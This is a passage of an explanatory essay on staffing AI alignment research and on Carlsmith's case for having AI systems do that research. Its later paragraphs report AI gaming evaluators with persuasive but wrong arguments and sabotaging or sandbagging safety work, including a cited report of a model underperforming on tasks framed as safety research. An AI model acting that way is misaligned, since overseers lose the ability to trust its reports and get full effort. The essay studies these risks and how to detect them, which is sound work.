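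Programmes like these cannot replace senior researchers entirely, because somebody has to supervise the newcomers. Aaronson's most lasting contribution may be his students. One of his former undergraduates, Sam Gunn, has worked with other theorists on watermarks that would survive paraphrasing and translation, and Aaronson says that their insights go well beyond his own.

Newcomers can also bring in their teachers. Christiano worked on safety part-time during his doctorate in quantum computing, then left that field to work on safety. He helped develop the theory of debate and other oversight methods. Partly because of that work, Aaronson became convinced that the field was ready for theorists, about a decade after Christiano had been his student. Aaronson remarked that he was following in his own student's footsteps. An organisation that funds promising students may therefore also attract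 a few professors, though this might take ten years.

### Giving the work to AI systems

Many people in AI doubt that the field has ten years, which is one reason companies want AI systems to do alignment research. An AI system does not need tenure, and a company can run thousands of copies. AI already helps attract human researchers, since it wrote most of the problems in Levine's repository.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if AI starts to speed up the development of more capable AI, human safety researchers will be too few and too slow to keep up. He suggests aiming first for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building such a system should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, so anyone able to do the latter could build the AI researcher first and use it to help with the remaining work.

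Pessimists can accept this reasoning and still think that people will fail at the first step. Some would rather halt the development of more powerful AI and look for ways to increase human intelligence. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancing human abilities, but worries that it would take too long unless governments or companies greatly slow AI development.

His main concern is whether people can judge the research that AI produces. Judging is easiest when a task has a score. It is harder for experiments, but scientists have long experience checking each other's experiments, and he thinks much alignment research is normal science of this kind. Formal proofs are also relatively easy to check. Conceptual research, as he calls it, is the hardest to judge because often the only test is for people to think about it, as when they decide whether a proposed definition of honesty captures what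 we want from an AI.

Human experts have always had to judge conceptual research this way, but an AI's work may be harder for them to judge. Carlsmith points out that they usually know something about the person who did the research. A human colleague is probably trying to get the right answer, whereas an AI system may have learned to produce whatever its evaluators rate highly, and a persuasive but wrong argument could earn the same rating as a correct one. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a system trained on their ratings might mostly learn the preferences of whichever experts the company chose.

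This is the multitask problem with much stronger incentives. A professor paid a bonus for publishing still has some curiosity and professional pride, but a training procedure can adjust every part of an AI system to raise its score. Suppose a field divides its output equally between experiments and conceptual work. If AI multiplies the experiments by 100 and the conceptual work by 2, only about 2% of the field's output will be conceptual. That is still twice as much conceptual work as before, but experts may spend so much time reviewing experiments that nobody checks whether it is right.

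Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check, and using it to improve the checking. AI systems could run large numbers of experiments on how to detect deception, how training generalises to new situations, and how weaker judges can supervise stronger systems. If the resulting methods work, people could use them to decide how far to trust an AI's conceptual research. The plan depends on easier problems leading to harder ones, which Steinhardt and Muehlhauser disagreed about in 2014.

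All this assumes that the AI is not deliberately working against its overseers. Carlsmith also regards systems that sabotage their research or hide how capable they are as very serious dangers. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. A company that gives alignment research to AI may therefore still have the old difficulty of getting full effort on the problem it cares about.

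Carlsmith also lists more ordinary obstacles. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent research to train AI systems on and few experts to give feedback. Companies may fail to do the tedious work of adapting these systems to alignment research, or may not give them enough computing power and time.

The shortage of experts could give outside researchers a different role. A mathematician who would not give up a year for alignment might agree to spend an afternoon a week looking for mistakes in an AI's arguments, especially in their own subject. This would be a much smaller commitment than changing fields, and they would not need to find the question interesting enough to pursue themselves. But they could only say whether the mathematics was right. They would still have to learn a good deal about alignment to judge whether a theorem would make an AI system safer.
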